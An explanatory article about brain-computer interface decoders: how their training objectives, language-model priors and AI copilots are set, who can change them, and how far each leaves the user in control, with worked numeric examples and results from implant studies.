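# Who controls the objectives of AI decoders in brain-computer interfaces

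## How a brain implant's decoder works and where its objective is set

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands, text, speech or adjustments to electrical stimulation. Implanted BCIs record from electrodes in the brain, on its surface or in a nearby blood vessel. Most people with an implanted BCI have paralysis from a spinal injury, a stroke or a disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The recordings help them only after software called a decoder works out what they were trying to do.

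Engineers fit a decoder to data, which requires them to specify what counts as a good output. This specification is the decoder's objective. Engineers use a measurable proxy for goals such as "move the cursor where the user wants it," because nobody can directly measure what the user wants. Someone chooses the proxy, and because much of the software can sit outside the body, someone may be able to change it long after the surgery.

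Only about 90 people had received a brain implant to control assistive technology over two decades, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (November 2025). No such device was then approved for general clinical use. That changed in March 2026, when China's regulator registered NEO, a system from Neuracle that reads signals from just outside the brain's outer membrane and drives an external aid for the hand. Chu, in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, calls it the world's first invasive BCI cleared for clinical use. Liu Qiyu (2026) reported in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* that a patient at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai received the first commercial implant on 13 July.

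In the United States, Elon Musk's company Neuralink has had more than 30 participants to date, up from at least 13 a year earlier. In November 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that this is not approval of the implant, which remains investigational, and that a successful trial would not automatically allow Neuralink to sell it. Paradromics, a competitor in Texas, began human trials in 2026 and is still running an early feasibility study. The devices are moving into homes faster than evidence about them is accumulating. Tu (2026) reviewed their clinical safety and found that patient groups were small and sometimes overlapped, and that long-term follow-up was incomplete.

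### From electrode to screen

Suppose a woman who cannot move her arms wants to push a cursor to the right, onto a letter. She attempts or imagines the movement. Many neurons in the hand area of motor cortex fire faster for one direction than for others, even in people with paralysis. Her attempt therefore produces a different firing pattern from an attempt to move left or up.

Neuralink's *Pager Plays MindPong* describes how the company's implant, demonstrated in a macaque, processes neural signals. The implant amplifies and digitises the voltage at each of 1,024 electrodes. Its onboard algorithms detect and count the brief spikes that occur when a neuron fires. As its last step, the implant sends the 1,024 counts to a computer over Bluetooth every 25 milliseconds.

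The computer does the decoding. It adds up the counts over several windows, from the latest 25 milliseconds to the past 250, because different neurons carry information at different speeds. It multiplies each total by a weight and sums the results, once for horizontal velocity and once for vertical. Adding up these velocities over time gives the cursor's path. The decoder is also outside the skull in the human trial, where Neuralink's *PRIME Study Brochure* (2023) describes an app that decodes intended movement from the signals the implant records. In this design an engineer can replace the whole decoder without changing the firmware, the software stored in the implant.

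Smoothing and gain also affect how the decoder's output moves the cursor. Smoothing blends each new velocity with the previous ones, which steadies the cursor but slows its response. Gain sets how far the cursor travels for a given signal. In the Nature Biomedical Engineering paper *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues adjusted both by hand in their participant's first session and then left them unchanged. This is a minor choice, but it means the researchers decided how to trade steadiness against speed for the user.

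The last stage is the application. A separate decoder may detect an attempted click, or the software may register a click when the cursor hovers over a button for, say, half a second. The click's effect depends on the program on the screen, which the implant's maker may not have written. According to *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* (Shryock, 2026), the FDA now lets people with the Paradromics implant connect their own laptops, tablets and phones without a separate sign-off for each device.

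### Who supplies the right answer

The weights in the decoder come from a calibration session. A target appears, the user attempts to move towards it, and the system records the neural activity. A fitting procedure then searches for the weights that bring the decoder's output as close as possible to what the user presumably intended. The loss function defines "close" with a formula that gives a larger number the further the output is from the presumed intent.

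For velocity, a common loss is squared error. Take the horizontal gap between output and presumed intent and square it, do the same for the vertical gap, and add the two. Say the decoder's output at some instant is (0.8, 0.3), meaning mostly rightward and slightly up. The error depends on what the developer takes the user to have meant:

- Presumed intent straight right, (1, 0): (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13
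- Presumed intent up and to the right, (0.6, 0.8): (0.6 − 0.8)² + (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29

The brain activity and the output are the same in both lines, so the developer's answer alone determines which way the weights move. Fitting lowers the vertical output towards 0 when the answer is "straight right" and raises it towards 0.8 when the answer is "up and to the right".

If an animal can move, engineers can record a joystick alongside its neurons and check the decoder against the joystick's movement. Even then, as *Neuroprosthetic Decoder Training as Imitation Learning* points out, they are assuming that the visible movement reflects the intention. Engineers have no such movement to record from a person with paralysis. In the usual workaround, which Neuralink describes, the cursor travels to each target by itself while the person imagines guiding it, and engineers treat the cursor's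 motion as the person's intent.

Research groups make different assumptions about the movement a user intends. For most of the sessions in *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, the researchers assumed that the user wanted a constant speed while far from the target, and they discarded the data from nearby. For the participant's first session, they assumed instead that the intended speed grew with distance. The decoder that two of the three participants used in *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis* rests on the assumption that the user always means to go directly to the target. *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling* compares two rules. One rotates the decoded velocity to point at the target and keeps its speed. The other derives the intended velocity from a model of the user as a controller who continually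 corrects the cursor. Developers also choose which velocities a user can express. Nearly all cursor implants allow any velocity, but *Less is more* tests a decoder that offers only a small set of velocities, including zero.

The assumption that a user wants to move the cursor straight to the target is mostly harmless. Volunteers asked to hit a target generally do want to hit it, and a bad assumption tends to show up quickly as poor cursor control. But if someone would rather curve around the button that closes the window, the loss function counts the detour as error. The assumption is also less reliable outside the laboratory, where no cue shows what the user was trying to do.

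### Drift and recalibration

A decoder that works well today may be nearly useless in two weeks because the electrodes shift slightly, the hardware degrades, and the user's neurons and behaviour change. Wilson and colleagues measured this decline in 73 recording sessions, held from 2016 to 2021, from one man with a spinal cord injury, participant T5 in the BrainGate2 trial.

The neurons' average firing rates shifted, which added a constant unwanted push to the cursor. The ratio of that push to the strongest signal T5 could produce averaged 0.24 on fresh data from the same session. After one to two weeks, the median ratio was about 0.79, which the researchers judged high enough to make control almost impossible. Software can subtract a constant push fairly easily, but neurons also change the direction of movement they respond to most strongly, which is harder to correct. The angle between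 the weights of decoders fitted to different sets of data was about 41 degrees within a session and about 71 degrees after one to two weeks. The share of the intended movement that a decoder could account for fell from 0.39 to 0.21.

The standard remedy is to recalibrate the decoder by refitting it on a new round of cued targets. This works, but the user cannot do anything else with the device during recalibration and may have to repeat it daily.

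Wilson and colleagues wanted to do without the cues. Their method, PRI-T (short for probabilistic retrospective inference of targets), works backwards from the path of the cursor to where the user was probably heading. It divides the screen into a 20-by-20 grid and treats one of the 400 squares as the true target. It assumes that the target stays put from one 20-millisecond step to the next with probability 0.999, and otherwise jumps to any other square with equal chance. It also assumes that the cursor tends to point towards the target, less reliably when it is close. A hidden Markov model, a standard tool for inferring a hidden sequence from noisy observations, then computes the likeliest series of targets and a degree of confidence for each moment. The decoder's new weights D are those that minimise

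Σ wₜ ‖ŷₜ − D xₜ‖²

Here xₜ is the set of firing rates at time t, ŷₜ is the arrow from the cursor to the inferred target, and wₜ is the confidence squared, so low-confidence moments count for little. This is the squared error from the earlier example, with a statistical guess at the target replacing the researcher's cue.

A single refit across a long gap failed, as did the other methods the team tried, but frequent refits did much better. In a 60-day simulation, the user took 1.50 seconds to reach a target with daily updates, 1.54 seconds with full cued recalibration, and 9.57 seconds with the original decoder when only its gain was retuned. T5 himself then used PRI-T over 28 days with no cued refitting after the first day. PRI-T consistently beat both a fixed decoder and a method that realigns new neural signals with the first day's pattern.

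That is good evidence from one man steering towards targets on a screen. The evidence for everyday computing is weaker. The team tested the method on recordings of a second participant, T11, writing email and browsing the web, so he never steered with the resulting decoder. Weighting by confidence, which had helped with T5's data, made the decoder worse on T11's.

The method seems to work because the user is in the loop. When the cursor veers off, T5 sees the error and steers against it, and his corrections show where he wants to go. This gives him more influence over the decoder than a person who only follows cues. But the answer key is now a model of how users behave, and developers can put other things into that model. Wilson and colleagues treated every square as equally likely to keep the method general, but they note that a version for typing could use the frequencies of letter pairs.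 That would probably make typing faster, but it would also bias each refit towards what people usually type. A user with unusual things to write might never learn why the keyboard had become harder to use.

Users may not notice this kind of recalibration because it needs nothing from them. During calibration in *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, the software refitted the decoder every two or three seconds and swapped in the new version immediately, even in the middle of a movement. Nobody can approve each change at that rate, so any control users have must be over the rule that generates the updates.

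### Decoding errors and wrong objectives

When the cursor goes left although the user meant right, the decoder has wrongly estimated the user's intention, even though its objective was fine. Better electrodes, more data or a fresh calibration will usually reduce such decoding errors. When the objective itself is wrong, the software does what its developers fitted it to do but still serves the user badly, and more data only makes it better at the wrong thing. One way to tell the two faults apart is to ask whether the user's complaint would go away if the decoder met its objective perfectly.

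Accuracy can be the wrong objective for a decoder. Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied decoders that repeatedly estimate which of several goals a person has in mind, while a simulated robot moves toward the most likely one. They scored each decoder by its regret, the extra distance from the goal, added up over time, compared with a robot that was given the goal at the start. Five artificial decoders, each right half the time, produced regrets ranging from 22.7 to 162.6 because their mistakes followed different patterns. If each goal produces its own mix of estimates, the robot can identify the goal by accumulating them. When two goals produce the same mix, more estimates can't separate them, and regret grows for as long as the task lasts. By this argument, a decoder that is right 90% of the time can still be unsuitable for the task.

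The same paper also includes an example with real brain activity, recorded from the scalp. Two decoders for one person had identical accuracy, 35.1%, on the validation data used to choose between them, but their regret differed 9.6-fold on new data. Their accuracies on the new data also differed (48.3% and 34.7%), which may explain part of the gap, so the artificial decoders are clearer evidence. Still, a developer who chose by validation accuracy alone could have given the user the worse decoder without any sign of trouble.

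The distinction is not always clear. Nancy Smith, who was paralysed from the neck down, played simple melodies through an implant by imagining an on-screen keyboard. According to Scientific American, the system detected her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to, and to her the keys seemed to "just automatically hit themselves". A loss function that scores correct notes would register no error here. But if Smith wanted to play the melodies herself, and not only to hear them, something had still gone wrong for her.

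### Where objectives enter, and who can reach them

The training loss is the most technical place where an objective is set, but in many systems it is probably not the most important. A speech decoder also has a language model prior, which gives weight to word sequences that are likely in general, regardless of the neural signal. A system that shares control with its user has an assistance policy, the rules for when the software acts, makes a suggestion, prompts the user or waits. An implant that stimulates the brain has a target for the signal it is meant to change.

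| Where an objective enters | What someone decides there | Who can ordinarily reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training loss | What counts as the right output, and which mistakes matter most | The developer; in a trial, the research team |
| Language model prior | How far likely wording can override a weak neural signal | The developer; the supplier of the language model |
| Assistance policy | When software acts for the user and when it leaves control alone | The developer; the supplier of any AI model; the user, if the settings allow it |
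| Stimulation target | Which brain signal to hold in which range | The manufacturer, who fixes the options; the clinician, who picks among them |
| Application rules | What appears on the screen and what a click does | The makers of apps and operating systems; the user or a caregiver |

The table has no separate row for intruders because they could appear in any row. Someone who gains control of the outside computer, the clinician's programmer (the equipment that reads and changes an implant's settings) or the update channel (the route by which new software arrives) has the same powers as its rightful operator. Regulators influence the objective only indirectly, by limiting which changes a company may make without their permission.

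The user appears in the table twice, both times near the outer end of the chain, although some users put a great deal of work into their decoders. UCLH's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* reports that Paul, the first person in Britain to receive a Neuralink implant, was working every day at home to improve his calibration and exploring uses for the device with the company's engineers. Work like this shapes the decoder's weights, but it does not by itself give him any power over the loss those weights are trained to minimise.

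Companies are making some of these choices now. Researchers at Synchron, a New York firm whose implant sits in a blood vessel, have found in unpublished work that they can detect a brain signal just before a user selects the wrong option. The software could use this signal to correct the mistake automatically, which would be quicker but would mean acting on the user's behalf. Tom Oxley, Synchron's chief executive, told Scientific American that the company must decide what to do with the finding. Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, described AI as a "dial" that lets users trade agency for speed. If he is right, it matters a good deal whether users can adjust the setting themselves.

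The same questions apply to any of these devices, whether it moves a cursor, produces speech or stimulates the brain:

- Who chose the objective?
- Who can change it after surgery, and by what route?
- Can the user see that it has changed, and in what way?
- Can the user refuse the change and still have a working device?
- Can the user go back to the earlier version?
- Can the user switch the function off, or the whole system?

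During T5's month with PRI-T, the researchers chose the loss and could alter the decoder between blocks of trials. T5 could see how well the cursor moved. That is useful, and may be most of what a person needs in a cursor task, but it shows only the effect of a change. A cursor can become faster because the decoder reads the user better or because it relies more on a guess about where users usually go, and the two look much the same.

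If the old version of the decoder stops working as the brain's signals drift, a user who doesn't want an update has to choose between its new objective and having no working device. Switching the decoder off can also be difficult, because a person who can speak or move only through the implant has to give the command through the decoder itself, unless the designers have provided another way, such as an eye movement or a switch operated by a caregiver.

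## Language models that complete a user's words

Bradford Smith has ALS and cannot speak. In 2025, after receiving a Neuralink implant, he wrote on the social network X, "I am typing this with my brain," and invited questions. According to Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan*, he used Grok, a chatbot made by another of Elon Musk's companies, to draft replies.

The implant and the chatbot had separate functions. The implant let Smith move a cursor, which he could use to type, consult Grok, and post or discard its replies. Grok composed text from what he gave it, as it would for someone using a keyboard.

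Smith has said that he is responsible for the content. That seems fair, since a minister who reads out a speechwriter's draft is answerable for every word of it. But being responsible for words is different from writing them. People who put questions to Smith presumably wanted to know what he thought and how he would put it, and they had no reliable way to tell which phrases were his. Eran Klein, a neurologist and ethicist at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review, as quoted by Futurism, that there is "a trade-off between speed and accuracy", where accuracy presumably means fidelity to what Smith wanted to say. A drafted reply takes far less cursor work than a typed one because Grok chooses the words.

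Smith can at least tell which words are his own, because he asks for a draft and reads it before deciding whether to use it. In most speech implants, the language model is part of the decoder and acts before the user sees a finished sentence, so the user has no unaltered version to compare it with.

### From brain signal to sentence

In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed one man with ALS, participant T15, through nearly two years with a speech implant. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to talk, software condenses the activity at those electrodes into 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns these numbers into probabilities for silence and for each of the 39 phonemes, or basic sounds, of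 American English.

These probabilities only roughly indicate the sentence. "No" and "new" differ by one vowel, and the sounds alone often don't show where one word ends and the next begins. An n-gram model, which stores how often short runs of words occur in a large body of text, therefore searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for sentences that fit. Once T15 has finished the sentence, a large language model rescores the leading candidates. Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface*, identify it as OPT 6.7b, which runs on the computers in his home rather than on a company's server. With the latest decoder, he waits a median of 1.8 seconds for the final text, and the language models account for about 1.6 seconds of that.

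A common way to rank the candidates is to give each one a score:

score = log p(signal | words) + λ log p(words)

- p(signal | words) is the probability of the recorded brain activity if the user were trying to say those words. Developers estimate it, or a stand-in for it, from the user's own recordings.
- p(words) is the language model prior, the general probability of that word sequence. It comes from text that other people wrote.
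- λ (lambda) is the weight on the prior. At 0 the prior has no effect, and at 1 it counts in full.
- The logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The candidate with the highest score appears on the screen.

In an invented example, a woman wants to tell her carer "no visitors today". Her brain activity favours that sentence over "new visitors today" by 2 to 1, but the language model favours "new visitors today" by 10 to 1.

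- At λ = 1, the prior's 10 to 1 outweighs the signal's 2 to 1. "New visitors today" wins by 5 to 1.
- At λ = 0.2, the prior shrinks to 10 to the power of 0.2, or about 1.6 to 1. "No visitors today" wins narrowly, by about 1.3 to 1.

The result flips at λ = 0.30 (log 2 divided by log 10). Her brain activity is the same at every value of λ, so the developer's choice of λ determines the sentence.

Setting λ = 1 gives Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior knowledge. Bayes' rule gives the right answer only if both probabilities are right, and a prior built from other people's text describes what other people tend to write. In practice, developers tend to try several values on sentences whose correct wording they know and keep the value that produces the fewest errors. If most of the test sentences are ordinary, this procedure tends to select a heavy prior, which leads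 to more errors on unusual sentences. At λ = 1, the woman's brain activity would have to favour "no" by more than 10 to 1 before the decoder printed it.

Matt Angle describes AI as a "dial" between agency and speed, and λ is almost literally such a dial. T15 can adjust much of his system, including cursor speed, click sensitivity and a profanity filter. Neither Card and colleagues nor Peracha and colleagues list the weight of the language model among the controls.

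Some newer decoders have no separate λ because a single network learns the patterns of the language while learning to turn brain activity into text. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn in their review, *From Neurons to Conversation*, that models which condition each word on the previous ones rely more on learned priors. They recommend keeping three parts separate: an estimate from the neural signal, a language prior, and a rule for printing, revising or withholding a word. An outsider could then check how much each part contributed.

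### What speech implants achieve

The results below cover attempted speech, in which people try to say the words, and inner speech, in which they only imagine them. The inner-speech figures come from *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025). Word error rate is roughly the percentage of words the decoder gets wrong.

| What participants did | People | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
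| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempted speech, electrodes on the brain's surface (Khajehnejad and colleagues) | 1 | 50 | 15 | 26% |
| Attempted speech, electrodes in the cortex (Khajehnejad and colleagues) | 1 | 125,000 | 62 | 24% |
| Attempted speech with sound, T15 (Card and colleagues) | 1 | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% |
| Attempted speech without sound, T15 (Card and colleagues) | 1 | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |
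| Inner speech (Kunz and colleagues) | 3 | 50 | Self-paced | 14–33% |
| Inner speech (Kunz and colleagues) | 2 | 125,000 | Self-paced | 26–54% |

He, Siok and Wang (2026) point out in *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* that error rates are comparable only when the data, vocabulary and task match, and they mostly don't match across these rows. The two T15 rows are the closest to a fair comparison. T15 chose to stop voicing his attempts to speak because silent ones took less effort, and as a result he got faster and somewhat less accurate.

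All these figures come from sentences that researchers supplied, so T15's everyday use is more informative. Over 3,800 hours at home, he produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute, talked with his family and kept a full-time job. By his own ratings, the decoder got 53.3% of the sentences completely right. He corrected another 12.9%, rated 26.1% "mostly correct" and marked the remaining 7.7% or so as wrong.

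Part of the gap between 99% of words and 53% of sentences arises because a single wrong word makes the whole sentence count as wrong. T15's sentences averaged about 11 words. On prompts, the decoder got 96.5% of his silently spoken words right. If errors were independent, that accuracy would make about two thirds of 11-word sentences completely correct, more than the actual 53%. He used an older decoder for most of the period and often ran several sentences together, which may explain some of the difference, but Card and colleagues also acknowledge that accuracy in free conversation was not consistently as high as on prompts.

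These results still depend on individual volunteers, though that may be changing. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe a decoder trained jointly on six people with ALS or stroke, which made about half as many word errors on average as decoders trained on one person each. It adapted to a new user with fewer than 200 sentences, with an error rate below 7%. If that holds up, a company could ship one decoder to many people, and the company's choice of prior would affect all of them.

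A speech implant can also work without a language model. The same review includes a system that converts one person's attempted speech directly into a synthetic voice, with 10 milliseconds of processing delay. The review lists its components as a neural network and a vocoder, which generates the sound. The system has no fixed vocabulary, so it can in principle produce a name or an invented word. Listeners matched its output to the correct transcript 94.3% of the time. Matching is much easier than transcribing speech, so this figure does not show that the voice is as accurate as T15's text. But a mistake in such a system is likely to come out as a garbled sound, so the listener can tell that something has gone wrong.

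### What word error rate leaves out

Mistakes that pass through a language model often read as good English. T15 rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as "mostly correct". A colleague reading it on the screen could easily take it for a joke, because only T15 knew which words were not his.

Word error rate is the number of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the intended sentence, divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. If a user means "no visitors today", the outputs "new visitors today" and "no visitor today" each score one error in three words, although the first changes the meaning and any carer would understand the second. Khajehnejad and colleagues want researchers to report plausible changes of meaning separately, because they do more damage than slips the listener can repair.

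A low error rate also doesn't show whether the right words came from the user's brain signals or from the language model. If the signal for one word is lost and the language model fills the gap with the most likely word, the result counts as correct whenever that word is what the user meant. This will happen often with ordinary test sentences. Running the decoder again without the language model and publishing both results would address the problem. Two examples in the review show how much difference a language model can make. A system for attempted handwriting got 94.1% of characters right from the signal alone and over 99% with a language model. In a speech decoder, rescoring cut the word error rate from 25.6% to 19.4%.

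Those gains are worth having, and few users would want a decoder without a language model. But the output doesn't show which words depended on the model. He and colleagues describe this as a problem of "who said what" in systems that share control with the user. Khajehnejad and colleagues propose the label "co-expression" for software that paraphrases, summarises or predicts how a sentence will continue, and they want users to be able to opt out of it. Smith's Grok drafts clearly belong under that label. A decoder that only chooses between similar-sounding sentences is much closer to transcription, though it becomes less so as its λ increases.

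A confidence display would help only if developers build it carefully. In the invented example at λ = 1, the decoder favours the wrong sentence by 5 to 1, which a screen might present as 83% confidence. That figure hides the fact that the woman's brain activity favoured the correct sentence. A better warning would compare the ranking from the signal alone with the final ranking and ask her to choose when they disagree. This would take her a few seconds, and only on sentences where the prior had outweighed her brain signal.

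### Starting, stopping and inner speech

The speech decoder in T15's home runs continuously and begins a sentence when it detects that he is trying to speak. He ends the sentence by looking at a "Done" button or waiting six seconds. An eye tracker operates the buttons, so they don't depend on the neural decoder, and a care partner can also click for him with a mouse. T15 can turn on a privacy mode, in which the system works as usual but saves nothing. The research team added this mode 462 days after his surgery.

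Automatic starting is acceptable only if the software can distinguish attempted speech from thought. Kunz and colleagues compared the two in four people with electrodes in motor cortex. The participants attempted to say, imagined, heard and read seven short words. In the regions that responded to inner speech, imagining a word generally produced a weaker version of the neural pattern produced by attempting to say it aloud. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance.

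The researchers then looked for inner speech that participants had not been told to produce. Two participants counted shapes of one kind in a grid, without being told to count in words. A decoder restricted to numbers produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted. The team also asked participants to think about things such as a favourite film quotation. The output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase, and the team withheld it, partly to protect the participants' privacy. The implants thus picked up fragments of verbal thought in tasks that encourage it, but the decoders did not produce complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

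One safeguard relies on a difference between attempted and inner speech. Trying to speak shifts the neurons' average activity in a consistent direction, even in a participant who can move only his eyes. Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder on both attempted and imagined sentences, labelling the imagined ones as silence. On recorded data, it decoded attempted speech as well as before and produced far less output for inner speech. They have not yet tested it in live use.

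The developer built this safeguard into the training objective by labeling private thoughts as requiring no output. The same developer, or a successor, could retrain the decoder without those labels, and users might not notice until a private thought appeared on the screen.

The other safeguard suits systems that decode inner speech on purpose. Participants liked such a system because it took less physical effort and looked more natural than struggling to speak, but it cannot use the attempt to speak as a signal that the user wants to be heard. Kunz and colleagues therefore added a mental password, a keyword that the user says internally to unlock the decoder. In live tests with one participant, T12, the software correctly detected the presence or absence of the keyword 98.75% of the time (95% confidence interval 93.2% to 99.97%). These figures fit one mistake in about 80 trials.

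This result is promising, but the test was short. T15 uses his system for about ten hours a day, and 80 trials cannot show how often a lock would open by accident in ten hours of ordinary thinking. A user also needs a way to lock the system again when the decoder performs badly, and an eye-operated button is probably safer for that than another password. Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend combining a deliberate "push-to-talk" signal to start decoding with confirmation when the software is unsure or the consequences are serious.

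### Checking and correcting the words

T15's words appear on the screen as he tries to say them, so anyone in the room can read them before he has checked them. But he decides whether a synthetic version of his former voice reads the sentence aloud and whether the system types it into his computer. He also rates each sentence, so the people around him know how far to trust it.

The ratings also affect what the decoder learns. The offline training set contains prompted sentences and those that T15 confirmed as correct. During the day the software refits itself in the background and keeps a new version only if it does better on sentences the software has held back. T15 doesn't approve each update, but the system depends on his judgement of what he meant, whereas the cursor decoder in T5's trial had to infer what its user meant. Sentences that T15 leaves at "mostly correct" stay out of the offline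 set, so it probably contains too few of the phrases that the decoder handles worst.

Peracha and colleagues developed the correction screen with T15 over 22 months. At first he had to say the whole sentence again if a word was wrong, which proved impractical. The next version offered alternative sentences, and a later one added alternatives for single words. In the current version he can do both on one screen, add or delete words, refresh the suggestions or type on an on-screen keyboard. Each redesign took more of his time and the last one gave him better results:

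| Version of the correction screen | Average time spent correcting | Sentences fully correct afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alternative sentences only | 19 seconds | 40% |
| Sentences and words on separate screens | 34 seconds | 41% |
| Sentences and words on one screen, with editing and a keyboard | 62 seconds | 59% |

T15 seems to have wanted finer control. He used word-level editing for 91% of the sentences he successfully corrected, although picking a whole alternative sentence was quicker. Language models generate the suggestions, so the menu can lack an unusual word he wanted. When he typed a replacement himself, 76% of sentences ended up fully correct, compared with 65% for the other ways of editing.

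The keyboard also handles names and passwords, which rarely appear in the text that language models learn from. A personal vocabulary could reduce this typing by assigning a higher prior probability to the names and phrases a person uses, but it would require storing a record of how that person talks. Khajehnejad and colleagues argue that users should be able to inspect, correct and delete anything such a system stores about them.

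By a rough calculation, this control slows T15 to less than a third of his usual speed when he corrects a sentence word by word. The sentences he fixed this way averaged 18 words and took 46 seconds to correct. At his usual 56 words per minute, an 18-word sentence takes about 19 seconds to say, so saying and correcting it takes about 65 seconds, or 17 words per minute. That is still well above the 6.3 words per minute he managed with a head-operated mouse.

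T15 uses corrections sparingly. Spending a minute on one sentence may be worthwhile in a work report, but in conversation a minute's silence can be worse than a wrong word. For every sentence he corrected, he left about two as "mostly correct". He used that label when at least about two thirds of the words were right, so nearly a third of the words in some of these sentences may not have been the ones he was trying to say.

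## AI assistance that helps steer a cursor or robotic arm

Software can complete a movement much as a language model completes a sentence. It predicts where the user is heading and helps move the cursor or arm in that direction. Engineers call this shared autonomy or shared control, and they often call the AI that assists a copilot.

Jonathan Kao's laboratory at UCLA published a demonstration of AI assistance in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025. Instead of using implants, participants wore a cap that recorded electroencephalography (EEG), the brain's electrical activity measured at the scalp (UCLA Samueli Newsroom, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent*, 2025). This limits how far the results carry over to implants. The skull and other tissue blur and weaken the signal (Wang, Song and colleagues, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*,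 2026), so an EEG decoder probably leaves an AI more to correct than a good implant would.

### The UCLA copilot

Four people took part, three with no motor impairment and one paralysed from the waist down. The team's dataset record, *Data* (2025), describes a decoder that combines a neural network, which finds patterns in the EEG, with a Kalman filter, a standard method for turning a stream of noisy estimates into a steady one. The decoder adapted to each user and could drive the cursor or the arm by itself.

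Two copilots, one for the cursor and one for the arm, worked on top of this decoder. In *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, Hart (2025) cites a co-author, Sangjoon Lee, as saying that the AI used the surroundings (such as video of the robotic arm), the task dynamics, the control history and the decoder's current output. It did not rely on the user's eye movements.

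In the first task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the second, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks on a table to designated positions. All participants were significantly faster with the copilot than without it. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, which carries the publisher's release, reports a gain in cursor performance of 3.9 times for the paralysed participant and 2.1 times for the others. The paralysed participant moved the four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it.

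Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who was not involved in the study, called it a preliminary proof of concept in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). Only one participant was a patient, and his legs were paralyzed, so he was not among the patients who most need a robotic arm. The team had not designed the tasks to resemble daily life.

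The man did better with the copilot than without it, but that doesn't establish what Fernández added, that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user". When an experimenter picks the target, reaching it counts as success whether the user or the copilot did the steering. To judge how much control the man kept, one would want to know how often the copilot pulled towards a wrong target and whether he could correct it.

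Lee describes the copilot's model as a fairly simple form of reinforcement learning. The software learns by trial and error to raise a score, so whoever defines that score decides what counts as help.

### Blending two commands

*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes as common a formula that makes it easier to see how a user and an AI can share one movement. The formula is only an illustration here, not an account of how the UCLA copilots worked.

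command = (1 − α) × user + α × AI

α (alpha) is the AI's share of control. At 0 the user has full control, and at 1 the AI does. Suppose a woman steers a robotic arm straight up, at 90 degrees, while the AI has inferred a target to the right, at 0 degrees. Both commands are at full speed, defined as 1, and α is 0.7.

- Her command is (0, 1), which contributes 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.3).
- The AI's command is (1, 0), which contributes 0.7 × (1, 0) = (0.7, 0).
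- The arm receives (0.7, 0.3), a direction of about 23 degrees.

The arm therefore starts moving mostly towards the AI's target. Her natural response is to steer against it, but even if she points hard left, the horizontal command at this setting is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.4, so the arm still moves right. As long as the AI's guess doesn't change and it pushes at full speed, the arm will reach the AI's target whatever she does.

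She can overrule the AI only when α is below 0.5, and doing so takes effort and slows the arm. At α = 0.3, she can make the arm go straight up by aiming at about 115 degrees, 25 degrees past vertical, but the arm then travels at 63% of full speed. A person who has to aim that far off might well conclude that the decoder is bad, even though it has decoded her aim correctly.

A better-designed copilot would treat the user's resistance as evidence that its prediction of her goal was wrong. Designers can also let α, the level of assistance, vary. Farhadi and colleagues describe systems in which it rises with the software's confidence about the goal or changes in response to nearby obstacles. It can also depend on the user's instructions or on the software's estimate of how tired or engaged she is. These choices give the user very different amounts of control. She can influence a setting that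 follows her instructions, but one based on her estimated fatigue may let the software take over when she is least able to object.

### Goals that are not on the list

A copilot can only steer towards goals it can represent. Many systems start with a list of possible goals, give each a probability, and update the probabilities as the user moves. Others learn from examples what people tend to want, but Farhadi and colleagues note that these systems struggle with intentions outside their training data.

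In a hypothetical case, the software can choose between two targets on a table, a cup and a phone, but the user wants to push away a book that lies roughly behind the cup. The software starts by giving each target a probability of 50%. Each small movement she makes fits "cup" about twice as well as "phone", although she wants neither. After five movements, the odds are 32 to 1, and the software gives the cup a probability of 97%.

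The AI can't conclude that the user wants neither goal, because the two probabilities have to add up to 1. More movement only raises its confidence in one of the two goals. If α rises with confidence, the AI takes more control as the misunderstanding gets worse. A "something else" option would help, provided the software hands control back whenever none of the listed goals fits well. The UCLA tasks could not expose this problem because the experimenters chose each participant's goal in advance.

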